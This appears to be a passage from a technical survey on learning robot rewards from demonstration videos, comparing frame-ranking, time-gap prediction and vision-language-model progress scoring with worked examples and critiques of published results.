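Frame ranking comes from research on recognising actions in video. *Rank Pooling for Action Recognition* (2015) fits a ranking function to each video and uses the function's parameters as a compact description of it. *Shuffle and Learn* (2016) trains a network to check whether three frames are in order. Reverse order also counts as correct, because two frames of a person with a coffee cup could show the person picking it up or putting it down. A reward has to distinguish picking up from putting down, so the methods below assume that every video shows the same task ending in success.

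### Ranking ultrasound images

Burke and colleagues wanted a robot to press an ultrasound probe against a soft container of gel and find a lump of Blu Tack, about 30 by 20 mm, that stood in for a tumour. They recorded ten demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand while watching the ultrasound monitor. The demonstrator couldn't see the lump from outside and had to search for it, so image quality rose and fell before reaching a good view.

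Their model describes how the time labels could have arisen from rewards that nobody observes:

1. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, turns each ultrasound image into a short list of numbers.
2. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, assigns a reward r to each list. It makes similar rewards likely for similar images and favours rewards near zero unless the data point elsewhere.
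3. A weighted coin toss decides which of two images from the same demonstration wins. The image at time t₂ beats the image at time t₁ with probability σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model. The later image always wins in the training data, so fitting the model means finding rewards that make those wins likely.

The coin toss tolerates a dip in the reward. Suppose views of the lump come after empty views in nine comparisons out of ten. In the tenth, the demonstrator found the lump and then lost it behind an air pocket. A rule that the later image must always score higher could not rank the two kinds of view consistently. With the coin toss, if the reward is 2 for the lump and 0 for an empty view, the loss is about 0.13 for each of the nine ordinary comparisons and 2.13 for the tenth, or 3.27 in total. Equal rewards would give a total loss of 6.93.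 The loss is lowest when the gap between the rewards is log 9, about 2.2, which gives the lump a 90% chance of winning, as in the data. This tolerance depends on similar images getting similar scores, which the first two steps provide.

The main comparison was with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the simulated grid worlds described earlier, it matched ranking when the demonstrator went straight to the target, with an average return of 9.58. When the demonstrator had to search first, its return fell to 3.31, less than half of ranking's. Maximum-entropy methods treat states that appear often as valuable, and a demonstrator who is searching spends much of the time in the wrong places. Ranking also gets more training data from each demonstration. Burke and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of images from their ten demonstrations, while the maximum-entropy method had ten data points,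 one per demonstration.

The researchers ran 15 trials with each reward on the real robot. As it searched, the robot built a map from probe positions to predicted rewards and used it to choose where to move next. The researchers scored the final images with a separate model fitted to human comparisons. The average rating was 0.254 (standard deviation 0.079) with the ranking reward and 0.119 (standard deviation 0.198) with the maximum-entropy reward. The ranking reward consistently led the robot to the lump, but the search covered a region of only 50 by 50 by 30 mm, which probably gave the robot little chance to find images unlike those in the demonstrations.

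*Intelligent Robotic Sonographer* (2023), a later ultrasound project that built on this method, argues that comparisons within one demonstration are biased because they lack global information. For example, a mediocre final view is ranked above every earlier view in its own demonstration, even if other demonstrations end with much better views.

### The ranking score in Rank2Reward

Rank2Reward, Yang and colleagues' method, uses the same kind of comparison to train policies by reinforcement learning. A network gives each frame s a number u(s), called its *utility*. Each image first passes through a frozen copy of R3M, the pretrained network from the comparison with VIP.

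Each training example is a pair of frames from anywhere in the same demonstration. The loss for the pair is the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier, also called the cross-entropy:

L = −log σ(u(later) − u(earlier))

(The first preference formula in the paper has the two frames the wrong way round, but its training objective has them right.)

To fix the zero point, Yang and colleagues set the utility of the first frame to zero. The probability that a frame s beats the first frame is then

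p(s) = σ(u(s))

The first frame gets a score of 0.5, and frames that clearly come later get scores closer to 1. The reward is log p(s). Yang and colleagues derive the logarithm by looking for a policy that is likely to make progress in every state it visits. They multiply the probabilities for all the states, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum of rewards. The reward is always negative, which matters if a rollout can end early.

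### A penalty for unfamiliar frames

Yang and colleagues' penalty for straying from the demonstrations grows as the policy's states become less like the expert's. If dᵉ(s) is how often the expert visits state s and dᵖ(s) is how often the policy does, the new objective is the average, over the states that the policy visits, of

log p(s) − α log(dᵖ(s) / dᵉ(s))

The average of the second logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

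Nobody knows either frequency for camera images, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. This classifier, the *discriminator* D, learns to tell expert frames from the policy's frames. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator outputs D(s) = dᵉ(s) / (dᵉ(s) + dᵖ(s)), so D/(1 − D) equals dᵉ/dᵖ. If the expert visits a state four times as often as the policy does, D is 0.8 and the ratio is 4. Substituting this ratio gives the combined reward:

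r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

Suppose α is 1 and the arm swings into a position that the ranking network mistakenly scores at p = 0.99. If the discriminator gives this frame D = 0.02, the reward is −0.01 − 3.89 = −3.90. A familiar frame from the middle of the task, with p = 0.73 and D = 0.5, has a reward of −0.31. If the policy visited states exactly as often as the expert, D would be 0.5 everywhere and only the ranking term would remain. The penalty also discourages a shorter route that no demonstrator took.

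The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the ranking network on pairs of frames from the demonstrations, for a fixed number of steps.
2. Run the current policy and store its frames in a buffer.
3. At regular intervals, update the discriminator with a batch of expert frames and a batch from the buffer.
4. Update the policy with the combined reward, then return to step 2.

The ranking network is fixed after step 1, while the discriminator keeps changing throughout training. Since the buffer also contains frames from older versions of the policy, the estimated ratio is only approximately right for the current policy. Yang and colleagues note that the discriminator is sensitive to changes in the background and that this kind of adversarial training is hard to keep stable.

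### Ranking without the discriminator

A simulated maze shows why the method needs the second term. The agent starts at the top left of a square with two walls, and the goal is at the bottom right. After training on 20 demonstrations, the ranking network gave high scores to places that no expert had visited, so moving greedily towards higher scores didn't necessarily lead to the goal. The training pairs contained only positions on the experts' paths, so nothing in the data corrected the scores elsewhere. At the start of policy training, the discriminator was crude and gave higher scores to the right half of the maze. By the end, it gave lower scores to most of the places the experts had avoided, and the combined reward had a sensible shape across the whole maze.

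Yang and colleagues also list a version with only the ranking term among their robot comparisons, but they give no numbers for it and don't discuss it. In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) compared their own ranking method with Rank2Reward, which they ran with and without a discriminator. On Meta-World, their method beat Rank2Reward when both used ranking alone, but it did worse than the versions with a discriminator. They suggest that these tasks need a lot of exploration and that their method sometimes gave high scores to plausible movements that didn't complete the task.

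Yang and colleagues already include the opposite test, removing the ranking term, as their AIRL baseline. They define the reward for AIRL, an older imitation method, as log D − log(1 − D), which is the second term of their own reward with α = 1.

### Results on simulated and real arms

The Meta-World experiments covered eight tasks with three random seeds each. The researchers measured average return under the benchmark's hand-written rewards rather than success rate. After 1.5 million steps, Rank2Reward clearly beat all the baselines on hammering, drawer opening, button pressing and assembly. It matched AIRL or did slightly better on reaching, pushing and door opening, so ranking added little on those tasks.

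ROT, which rewards a rollout for how closely its frames match those of a demonstration overall, noticeably outperformed Rank2Reward on pushing and door opening. It did poorly on reaching, the simplest task. Yang and colleagues skipped ROT's usual initial training, in which it copies the expert's actions, because their setting provides only video. With three seeds, the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

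They then trained a real xArm robot on six tasks and compared the results with those of GAIL, an imitation method that uses only a discriminator. Lower values are better in every row.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal (cm) | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal (cm) | 0 | 1.26 |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn the task | 4,391 | Failed |
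| Drawer opening | Steps needed to learn the task | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn the task | 79 | Failed |

Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice on the robot. The difference from GAIL is largest where the arm has to explore. GAIL's reward reflects only how closely the arm's frames resemble the expert's, whereas the ranking term also indicates which of two familiar frames is further along in the task. The table gives a single figure per task with no measure of spread, so it doesn't show how reliably the method learns.

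In their last experiment, Yang and colleagues used Ego4D, the collection of first-person videos that VIP also used. They trained on 20,000 clips, with the last frame of each clip as its goal. The ranking network received the goal as an extra input, and the discriminator learned to predict whether a frame and a goal came from the same clip. They then plotted the reward for four randomly chosen held-out clips. With the true goal, the reward generally rose over the clip. With a goal from another clip, it was lower and didn't rise consistently. They didn't train a policy on this reward. The lower values are also weak evidence that the network learned what the tasks involve, since a discriminator can often recognise a mismatched goal from the room alone.

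### The order of frames does not fix their spacing

Knowing the order of three frames doesn't determine how far apart their scores should be. Suppose one ranking network gives three frames of the drawer video utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and another gives them 0, 10 and 11. Both networks put the frames in the right order, so both have a VOC of 1. Their rewards are very different:

| | First frame | Second frame | Third frame |
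|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of the first network | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Score p(s) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Reward log p(s) | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| Utilities of the second network | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Score p(s) | 0.50 | 0.99995 | 0.99998 |
| Reward log p(s) | −0.69 | −0.00005 | −0.00002 |

The first network gives the arm noticeably more reward for reaching the third frame than for staying at the second, while the second network gives almost no more. If the second frame shows the gripper on the handle and the third shows the drawer open, the second network's reward gives the arm almost no incentive to pull.

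The rewards also depend on where zero falls on the utility scale. Subtracting 3 from all the utilities of the first network leaves its ranking loss unchanged but gives rewards of −3.05, −2.13 and −0.69. The reward now rises more from the second frame to the third than from the first to the second, the reverse of the original pattern. Yang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in theory by setting the first frame's utility to zero, but their published training objective has no term that enforces it.

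### Why the loss has no finite minimum

Added over all three pairs, the ranking loss is 0.49 for the first network and 0.31 for the second. But doubling the first network's utilities to 0, 2 and 6 lowers its loss to 0.15, and multiplying them by 10 lowers it to about 0.00005. Once every pair is in the right order, scaling up the utilities always lowers the loss, because the model gives the correct labels higher probability. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, while VIP's loss can fall without limit. In both cases, training can keep lowering the loss by making the numbers larger.

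Statisticians have long known about this problem in sports rankings. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957. The best estimates are all finite only if, however the teams are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other. A single video fails this condition wherever it is cut, because every later frame beats every earlier one. Butler and Whelan also show that the data don't determine the odds between two teams unless a chain of wins connects them. Rank2Reward never compares frames from different videos, so only the network's tendency to score similar images alike puts those videos on a common scale.

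Contradictory labels can produce a finite gap, as the ultrasound example did with log 9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for whole trajectories, where comparisons reveal only an order unless they contain a known kind of noise, in which case they also reveal sizes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the closest fit when no set of scores fits the observed preferences exactly. In frame ranking, however, the noise comes from demonstrators who search, retry or work in a different order, so a gap of log 9 measures how often one kind of view follows the other (nine times in ten), not how much of the task lies between them.

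When the labels don't conflict, other parts of training determine the scale of the scores, such as a penalty on large scores. With just two frames, the best gap between their scores is about 2.8 if the penalty is 0.01 times the squared gap, and about 4.7 if it is 0.001 times the squared gap. In Burke and colleagues' model, the Gaussian process has a similar effect because it makes very large rewards unlikely.

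The training algorithm also affects the shape. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models with this type of loss on data where every label can be satisfied. Under gradient descent, the weights keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their proportions converge to those of the widest-margin solution, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given size. If each frame of a single video had its own independent score, that solution would space the scores equally. Ranking would then produce the same straight line as the label t/T, even though the loss contains no term for spacing.

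Real networks behave differently because all frames share the same weights. Neighbouring frames that look almost identical will probably get similar scores, while a sudden visible change can produce a large gap. Soudry and colleagues also note that other training algorithms, such as the widely used Adam, tend towards different solutions. The spacing between scores therefore depends on what the images look like, which algorithm is used and when training stops. Longer training can make the reward less useful, because it pushes p(s) towards 1 for every frame after the first few.

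### How much the missing spacing matters

The results on the xArm show that a policy can learn from a ranking reward whose spacing is partly accidental. Later comparisons are less favourable to Rank2Reward, although they don't isolate the effect of spacing. Liu and colleagues criticise the method for predicting which frame comes later without predicting by how much. They ran it on ten Meta-World tasks with eight seeds, using the same image network and the same kind of success bonus as for TimeRewarder. TimeRewarder did better on nine of the ten tasks.

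They also examined individual rollouts. In one attempt to put a ball in a basket, the arm grasped the ball but never lifted it, and Rank2Reward correctly gave partial credit. In an attempt to open a window, the arm made the right movement in mid-air without touching the handle, and Rank2Reward scored it too highly because it looked like a success. That error comes more from unfamiliar frames than from spacing. Liu and colleagues also describe Rank2Reward as ordering adjacent frames, whereas the original method samples pairs from the whole video, so their version may differ from the original.

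Maksyuta and colleagues reward the policy for the rank correlation between its recent frames' scores and their order in time, so stretching the scores doesn't change the reward. On three levels of the Game Boy puzzle game Catrap, policies trained with their method succeeded 100%, 72% and 32% of the time, compared with 60%, 20% and 13% for Rank2Reward. In the best Rank2Reward runs, the total reward had almost no correlation with success during training. Their method uses a much larger pretrained model, which may account for part of the difference. On six Meta-World tasks with equal computing time, the results were closer. Rank2Reward did somewhat better on button pressing and hammering, and nearly as well on drawer opening.

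## Rewards from predicting how much time separates two frames

A ranking label records that frame 41 of a drawer video comes after frame 11, but not that 30 frames lie between them. A network can instead learn to predict that number, which determines how far apart the two frames' scores should be, while ranking determines only their order. Unlike the ranking loss, a squared-error loss also reaches its minimum at a finite prediction, because doubling a correct prediction of 30 frames makes it wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparisons are usually easier to collect than accurate progress scores. That matters when people provide the labels, but in a video the time between frames is as easy to get as their order.

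The time between two frames includes any pauses by the demonstrator, which can distort the prediction. Suppose ten videos each contain a frame of the gripper on the handle and a later frame of the open drawer. In nine videos, the two frames are 5 frames apart. In the tenth, the demonstrator stops to answer the phone, and they are 500 frames apart. A network trained with squared error to predict the gap learns the average, 54.5 frames, which is more than ten times the usual gap. A ranking network gets the same label from all ten videos, because the order of the two frames doesn't change.

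### Goal proximity

An early method predicts how close each state is in time to the end of the demonstration. Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, gave step t of a T-step demonstration the label

δᵀ⁻ᵗ, with δ = 0.95

The goal is labeled 1, a state 10 steps away 0.60, and a state 100 steps away 0.006. The reward is the increase in predicted proximity from one step to the next. If the predictions match the labels exactly, the last step of a demonstration gets a reward of 0.05, and a step taken 50 steps from the goal gets 0.004. The researchers also tried labels that fall linearly with distance from the goal and labels based on ranking, but the exponential labels did better on most tasks.

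When trained only on the demonstrations, the network gave high scores to some unfamiliar states, and the policy learned to visit them. Lee and colleagues therefore kept training the network on states the policy visited, all labeled 0. They also trained five networks and subtracted a small penalty where the networks' predictions differed.

The policy's frames are labelled 0 even when its attempt succeeds. If the expert and the policy visit each state on the expert's path equally often, the network's best prediction for each state is half the expert's label, which keeps the states in order. A state that only the policy visits gets a score near 0, even if it lies on a shorter route to the goal. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) criticises the method for discouraging exploration in this way.

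Lee and colleagues tested goal proximity on six simulated tasks, in which the policy received a map or exact measurements rather than camera images. In a grid of four rooms, the demonstrations covered only a quarter of the possible starting and goal positions. The policy still reached nearly 100% success within 2 million steps, compared with about 60% for directly copying the expert's actions. When a robot arm had to pick up a block, the policy trained with goal proximity succeeded 75% of the time. A policy trained with a discriminator reward succeeded 1% of the time, or 15% with extra regularisation.

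### An exploration bonus for NetHack

Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning About Progress From Experts*, added predicted time to an existing reward as a bonus for exploration. They worked with NetHack, a turn-based computer game in which a character explores a randomly generated dungeon. A full game can take more than 30,000 actions. Their model receives two screens, i and j, from the same game and learns to predict

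sign(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|)

The logarithm limits the influence of very long gaps. In the phone call example, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 8.3 frames instead of 54.5.

During play, the bonus was 0.01 times the predicted number of steps between the screen eight steps ago and the current one. An agent advancing at the experts' pace would get about 0.08 per step. With the discount factor of 0.997, an endless stream of these bonuses adds up to about 27, whereas five of the seven tasks gave a reward of 1,000 for reaching a target. The bonus could therefore lead the agent towards the target without outweighing the reward for reaching it.

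The model learned from 16,478 recorded sessions by ten of the best players, and the recordings didn't include the players' actions. The agents then trained for a billion steps per task. On four tasks, the agent with the bonus succeeded, while the competing methods earned no reward. The hardest task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, which an intermediate human player did in 48% of 170 games.

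The method can work even with poor demonstrations. In a smaller experiment on a 200 by 200 grid, the demonstrator chose a random move 97.5% of the time and the best move otherwise. The predicted times still pointed towards the goal from across the grid, and an agent with the bonus took much more direct paths than the demonstrator. Averaging over many demonstrations can recover a direction that is hard to see in any one of them.

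The NetHack screen normally includes a turn counter, which a model can use to predict the time between frames while learning little else. With the counter visible, the model's prediction error was much lower, but the agent explored badly because even random play advances the counter. Bruce and colleagues blanked it out, so the model had to rely on signs such as newly explored rooms, deeper levels and better armour. Only about 55% of this model's predictions came within 50% of the true gap, but they gave the agent a more useful reward. In robot videos, a wall clock or fading daylight could provide the same shortcut and would be harder to remove.

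Predictions over short gaps worked best. When the researchers rewarded the agent for its predicted distance from the first screen of the game, the signal was noisy and the agent did poorly. Even the short-gap bonus changed how the agents played. They accumulated predicted progress faster than the experts and took more risks than human players, who tend to be careful. Being careful takes time, and the bonus does not reward it.

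### How TimeRewarder learns

TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the idea to camera images. It labels frames u and v of a T-frame video with (v − u)/(T − 1). The labels run from −1 to 1 because the training pairs come in both orders.

The reversed pairs serve as built-in negative examples. A video of a drawer opening shows it closing when played backwards, so the model learns to give closing a negative score. But reversing successful demonstrations can't produce every kind of failure, such as a gripper closing on empty air.

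But training on pairs in both orders also changes what the model predicts when nothing in the two frames shows which is later. Such pairs have positive and negative labels equally often, so the best prediction is zero. A model trained only on forward pairs gets no negative labels. If it gave every unfamiliar step the usual label for adjacent frames, which is 0.01 in a video of 101 frames, an arm could move aimlessly for 100 steps and earn as much reward as a full demonstration.

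The reward will depend on adjacent frames, so Liu and colleagues choose short gaps more often, drawing a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In a video of 101 frames, about 19% of the training pairs are then adjacent and more than half are at most 10 frames apart. If all pairs were equally likely, 2% would be adjacent and 19% would be at most 10 frames apart.

The model predicts the time gap as a probability for each of 20 bins covering the range from −1 to 1, rather than as a single number. The target is *two-hot*, meaning it splits the probability between the two bins nearest the label. The two middle bins have centres at −0.05 and 0.05, so a label of 0.01 puts 40% on the lower bin and 60% on the upper one. The weighted average of the centres is then 0.01 again. One step forwards and one step backwards therefore differ only in which of the two middle bins gets the 60%.

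An image network pretrained with CLIP processes each frame separately, and a single linear layer combines the results. The model stays fixed after training on the videos, so unlike goal proximity, it never learns from the policy's own attempts. The reward is the predicted time from the current frame to the next, plus a bonus for success. In the experiments, the bonus was ten times the highest progress reward in the first 100 rollouts, and other sizes made little difference.

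### Results on Meta-World

Agents trained with TimeRewarder achieved nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks with only 200,000 simulator interactions per run. The tasks included opening a drawer, taking a nut off a peg and dropping a ball into a basket. Scripted policies provided the 100 videos per task, and Liu and colleagues repeated each run with eight random seeds. On nine tasks, agents trained with TimeRewarder also learned faster and ended with a higher success rate than those trained with the other learned rewards.

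It also beat Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on nine tasks. The researchers suggest that the hand-written rewards often give little information about progress before the gripper touches the object. But these runs lasted only 200,000 interactions, while the PPO results mentioned earlier, with roughly 90% success on most of the benchmark, took 20 million steps with hand-written rewards. The comparison therefore mainly measures how quickly a policy learns.

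Liu and colleagues varied the starting positions of the robot and objects more widely than the benchmark normally does. Baselines that match a rollout to a demonstration did poorly, and the researchers explain that these methods depend on nearly identical starting positions. The wider range is closer to real use, but it also favours methods that don't need a matching demonstration.

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on successful videos that it had not been trained on. Its VOC was at least 0.98 on nine tasks and 0.89 on drawer opening, while VIP's ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. TimeRewarder can therefore recover the order of frames in new expert videos, which is close to what it was trained to do. These results don't measure how it scores failures.

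The success signal, an important part of the method, came from the simulator in these experiments, although the researchers say that people or a vision-language model could easily supply it. In runs without it, described in an appendix, "no successes are achieved" within 200,000 frames, though the agent had begun to complete parts of the task. It is unclear whether this covers every method or only BCO, an imitation baseline that the appendix introduces in the preceding sentence. Either way, the main results used progress rewards and a success signal together, so they don't show that the videos alone are enough.

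The researchers also tested whether videos of people could replace most of the robot videos. For three tasks, they recorded 20 human demonstrations of a real-world copy of the task and added a single video from the simulator. Training on the human videos alone, or on the one simulated video alone, gave low success rates. Combining them raised success rates substantially, whether the human videos were shot from a fixed viewpoint or varying ones. When 100 simulated videos were already available, adding the human videos only made learning slightly faster.

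*ProgressFlip* (2026) uses TimeRewarder as a baseline on a long real-robot task, making a whiskey sour. TimeRewarder needs less computation than most of the other progress models in that comparison because it processes a single camera view with a CLIP network. STEAM, another of the methods compared, also learns from reversed pairs but runs three models at once.

### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues removed the three main components one at a time. The effects differed by task.

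| Change | Tasks that suffered most | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | Pushing with a stick, basketball | The model treats failed grasps as partial progress |
| No preference for short gaps | Pushing with a stick, window opening | The model misses small but important movements |
| One predicted number instead of bins | Basketball, taking a nut off a peg | The model smooths over brief decisive moments, such as lifting the ball |

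Failed grasps are common in the tasks where performance was worse without reversed pairs. A missed grasp doesn't look like a successful one played backwards, so this fits the idea that reversed pairs help partly by making zero the default score.

The bins may also help for a reason that the researchers don't discuss. If the rest of the network stays the same, a linear layer with one output can only add a number for the first frame to a number for the second, so the prediction is the difference between two single-frame scores. With 20 outputs converted into probabilities, the prediction can also depend on how the two frames relate. Results were similar with 10, 20 and 30 bins.

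Three larger changes also made the results worse. One variant measured progress only from the first frame of the video, as in the unsuccessful version of the NetHack bonus. Another predicted each frame's position in the video without seeing a second frame. A third put 32 shuffled frames back in order. Starting with an untrained image network also lowered success rates, but TimeRewarder still did better than Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR (which predicts where a frame lies between a start and a goal) when all three started this way.

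### Opening a window in mid-air

Liu and colleagues plotted one successful and one failed rollout for each of two tasks to show how the scores behave on failures. The failed rollouts are the two from the comparison with Rank2Reward. In the failed window rollout, where the arm never touched the handle, VIP gave too much credit, as Rank2Reward did. PROGRESSOR's score spiked early, before the arm had achieved anything. TimeRewarder's score rose only when the arm interacted with the window.

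In the basketball rollout, where the arm grasped the ball but didn't lift it, TimeRewarder and Rank2Reward gave partial credit. VIP gave none, and PROGRESSOR's score levelled off after the grasp.

The researchers picked these rollouts by hand as representative examples. One pair per task can illustrate an error but can't show how often a method makes it. The training labels don't guarantee the right answer for the window either, because the hand and the window move together in every demonstration, so a model could predict the time gap from the hand alone. The success rates suggest that such mistakes weren't frequent enough to prevent learning, but a policy that gestured in mid-air would also have missed the success bonus.

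### The demonstrator's pace becomes part of the reward

TimeRewarder divides by the length of the video, so each step of a slow demonstration gets a smaller reward. This does little harm if the demonstrator is equally slow throughout, because each step also covers less of the task. An uneven pace is more of a problem. Suppose two people pull the drawer open in exactly the same way, in 20 steps, but one takes 80 steps to reach the handle and the other takes 20. Each step of the pull is labeled 1/100 = 0.01 in the first video and 1/40 = 0.025 in the second. Because the movements are identical, the model can only predict a value in between.

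Pauses in a demonstration also count as progress, and the reward for them goes to the step that ends the pause. Suppose the demonstrator rests for 50 frames with the gripper on the handle and then starts to pull. Any two frames within the pause look the same, so their positive and negative labels cancel out and a policy earns nothing by resting there. But the first frame of the pull also forms a pair with each of the 50 resting frames, with gaps from 1 to 50. These pairs all look the same, so the model predicts their average gap, which is about 11 frames when short gaps are more likely and about 25 when all gaps are equally likely. In the first case, the step that starts the pull earns about 11 times the normal reward. If something visibly changes during the pause, such as the hand's position as it slowly drifts, the model can learn to reward that change as well.

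Methods that measure time in steps or seconds avoid the effect of a delay elsewhere in the video, but they make slow movements look more valuable. A slow demonstrator takes more steps to make the same change, so the model predicts a larger gap. Lee and colleagues write that slow and fast demonstrations result in the same progress, which is true of relative position in the video but not of their label. Halfway through a demonstration, the label is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 if 10 steps remain and 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08 if 50 remain. Current models for robots, such as *RynnValue* (2026), still have this problem. *RynnValue* keeps its predictions on the original time scale, so, as *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* points out, it learns from the speed, the pauses and the point at which each recording stops.

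## Vision-language models that put frames in order

The turn counter in NetHack let a model predict elapsed time while learning little about the game. When a vision-language model receives the frames of a video in order, it can use their position in the prompt the same way. Suppose a model receives 11 frames of a robot trying to open a drawer and has to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each. It can answer 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 without using the images. Those answers have a VOC of 1 for every video, even one in which the gripper never reaches the handle.

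Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, gave answers much like this. When the frames were in their original order, its percentages followed one of a few rising lines whatever the video showed, and VOC was about the same for failed attempts as for successful ones. They suspect that training on ordered videos makes the order itself a cue. The model also writes its answers one at a time, and after 10, 20 and 30 the most likely next number is 40.

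Shuffling the frames breaks the link between position and time. An answer based on position alone then has an average correlation of zero with the true order, so a model has to use the images to do better. It can still use clues to the time inside the images, such as a clock on the wall. The correct answer is also still chronological order, even if the demonstrator dropped something halfway through.

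*RynnValue* measures how much shuffling matters during training. Its test scores how well a model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's τ, another rank correlation between −1 and 1. The full model scored 0.704, and the same model trained without shuffling scored 0.159. Taking frames at equal intervals instead of random ones lowered the score almost as much, to 0.207, because regular gaps also make a standard curve easy to guess. After training, the model receives frames in chronological order.

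### Generative Value Learning

Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Ma and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses shuffling without any training. The prompt has three parts:

1. An instruction tells the model that it is an expert roboticist, names the task and asks for completion percentages. It warns that the frames are in random order.
2. The first frame of the video follows, with the statement that the task is 0% complete.
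3. The other frames follow in random order. For each one, the model writes a description and then a percentage.

The first frame serves as an anchor because many videos look just as plausible played backwards. The model also needs to see the frames together. When it scored each frame separately, the average VOC on part of RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for the full method.

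The prompt can also include example videos. *OpenGVL* (2025) prints this version of the prompt, which lists each example frame with its percentage. GVL derives those percentages from the frames' timing.

Ma and colleagues first tested GVL without examples on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, and most of the VOC scores were well above zero. On 500 videos of a two-armed robot doing 250 harder tasks, such as folding a dress, the median VOC was only 0.12. Adding one example of the same task raised it to 0.37, and the share of videos with a positive score rose from just over 60% to 90%. Videos of people doing the task also helped.

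The researchers interpret a low average as a sign of poor data. RoboNet, a dataset of robots exploring by themselves, averaged −0.85 with Gemini but 0.24 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the researchers, the two models differed mainly in how often they refused to answer or used the wrong format, and such responses seem to have counted as −1. A score near −1 therefore may not mean that the model put the frames in reverse order.

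Ma and colleagues trained real robots to copy demonstrations, giving more weight to steps where the percentage rose. Over ten trials per task, this beat plain copying on four of seven tasks, matched it on one and did worse on two. Those two tasks, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest VOC. The researchers blame the overhead camera, which showed too little detail.

Newer tests are less favourable to GVL. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, gave a similar prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, and used the answers to choose training data for long simulated tasks. They kept only the 10-step stretches of recorded attempts over which the percentage rose, and trained a policy to copy them. With frames in order, the percentage did not change over 95% of the stretches, a different failure from Gemini's steady rise, and the resulting policy never succeeded. Shuffling the frames raised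 the success rate to 34.1%, but copying everything without selection gave 44.2%. On a benchmark of much shorter tasks, frames in order worked better than shuffled ones.

Putting frames in order is also easier than judging how much of a task is complete. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates of task completion were off by an average of 33.6 percentage points with GVL's method and 24.9 when it was asked directly, although the inputs differed. Zhang and colleagues describe scores from models like these, used without further training, as a "semantic prior" that often needs normalising or other processing before it can serve as a reward.

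### VLAC: signed progress between two frames

With only two images, showing each pair in both orders does the work of shuffling. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, use such pairs to train VLAC. The model receives two images and a description of the task, and predicts what share of the remaining task lies between them. For frames i and j of a video with T frames, the label is

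(j − i) / (T − i)

In a video of 100 frames, the label for going from frame 20 to frame 60 is 40/80 = 0.5, and the label for going back is −40/40 = −1. The penalty for going back is always larger than the reward for going forward. The label for going from frame i to frame j in a video of T frames equals 1 − (T − j)/(T − i), and around any loop the fractions (T − j)/(T − i) multiply to 1. Their average is then at least 1, so the labels around the loop add up to zero or less. If the predictions match the labels, a policy can't gain reward by undoing and repeating its work.

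Dividing by the remaining time also keeps a delay before frame i from affecting the label. To handle pauses, Zhai and colleagues set the label to zero when two images differ by less than 1%. They also set it to zero when they deliberately pair a video with the wrong description, which they do 5% of the time. The training data included more than 3,000 hours of people handling objects and about 1,200 hours of public robot recordings.

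A simple test for the elapsed-time shortcut is to play a video backwards, which should make the scores fall. On a set of human videos called EgoDex, a version of VLAC trained without the main collection of human video had a VOC of 0.58 on forward videos and −0.41 on reversed ones. A correct ordering would give a positive VOC in both cases, so the negative figure means that the scores tended to rise even when the video ran backwards. When the human videos were included in training, the VOC was 0.05 forwards and 0.48 reversed. This removed the bias towards rising scores, but the scores then had almost no relation to frame order on the forward videos. In *RoboValue*, Liu and colleagues illustrate that current models can still fail this test.

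Zhai and colleagues then used VLAC to train a real robot arm on four tasks: sweeping a table, moving a bowl, unfolding a mat and scooping rice. The policy started by copying nearly 100 human-controlled demonstrations. VLAC scored every step and determined when the task was done. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90%. The final rates were 90%, 80%, 80% and 100%, in ten trials each.

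Three kinds of human help, such as restarting the robot from positions where it often failed, raised the average from 88% to between 90% and 98%. Without help, training was often unstable. If the robot went too long without a success, the policy deteriorated and could hardly recover. The results don't include a run with a different reward, such as a bare success signal, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from VLAC's progress scores.

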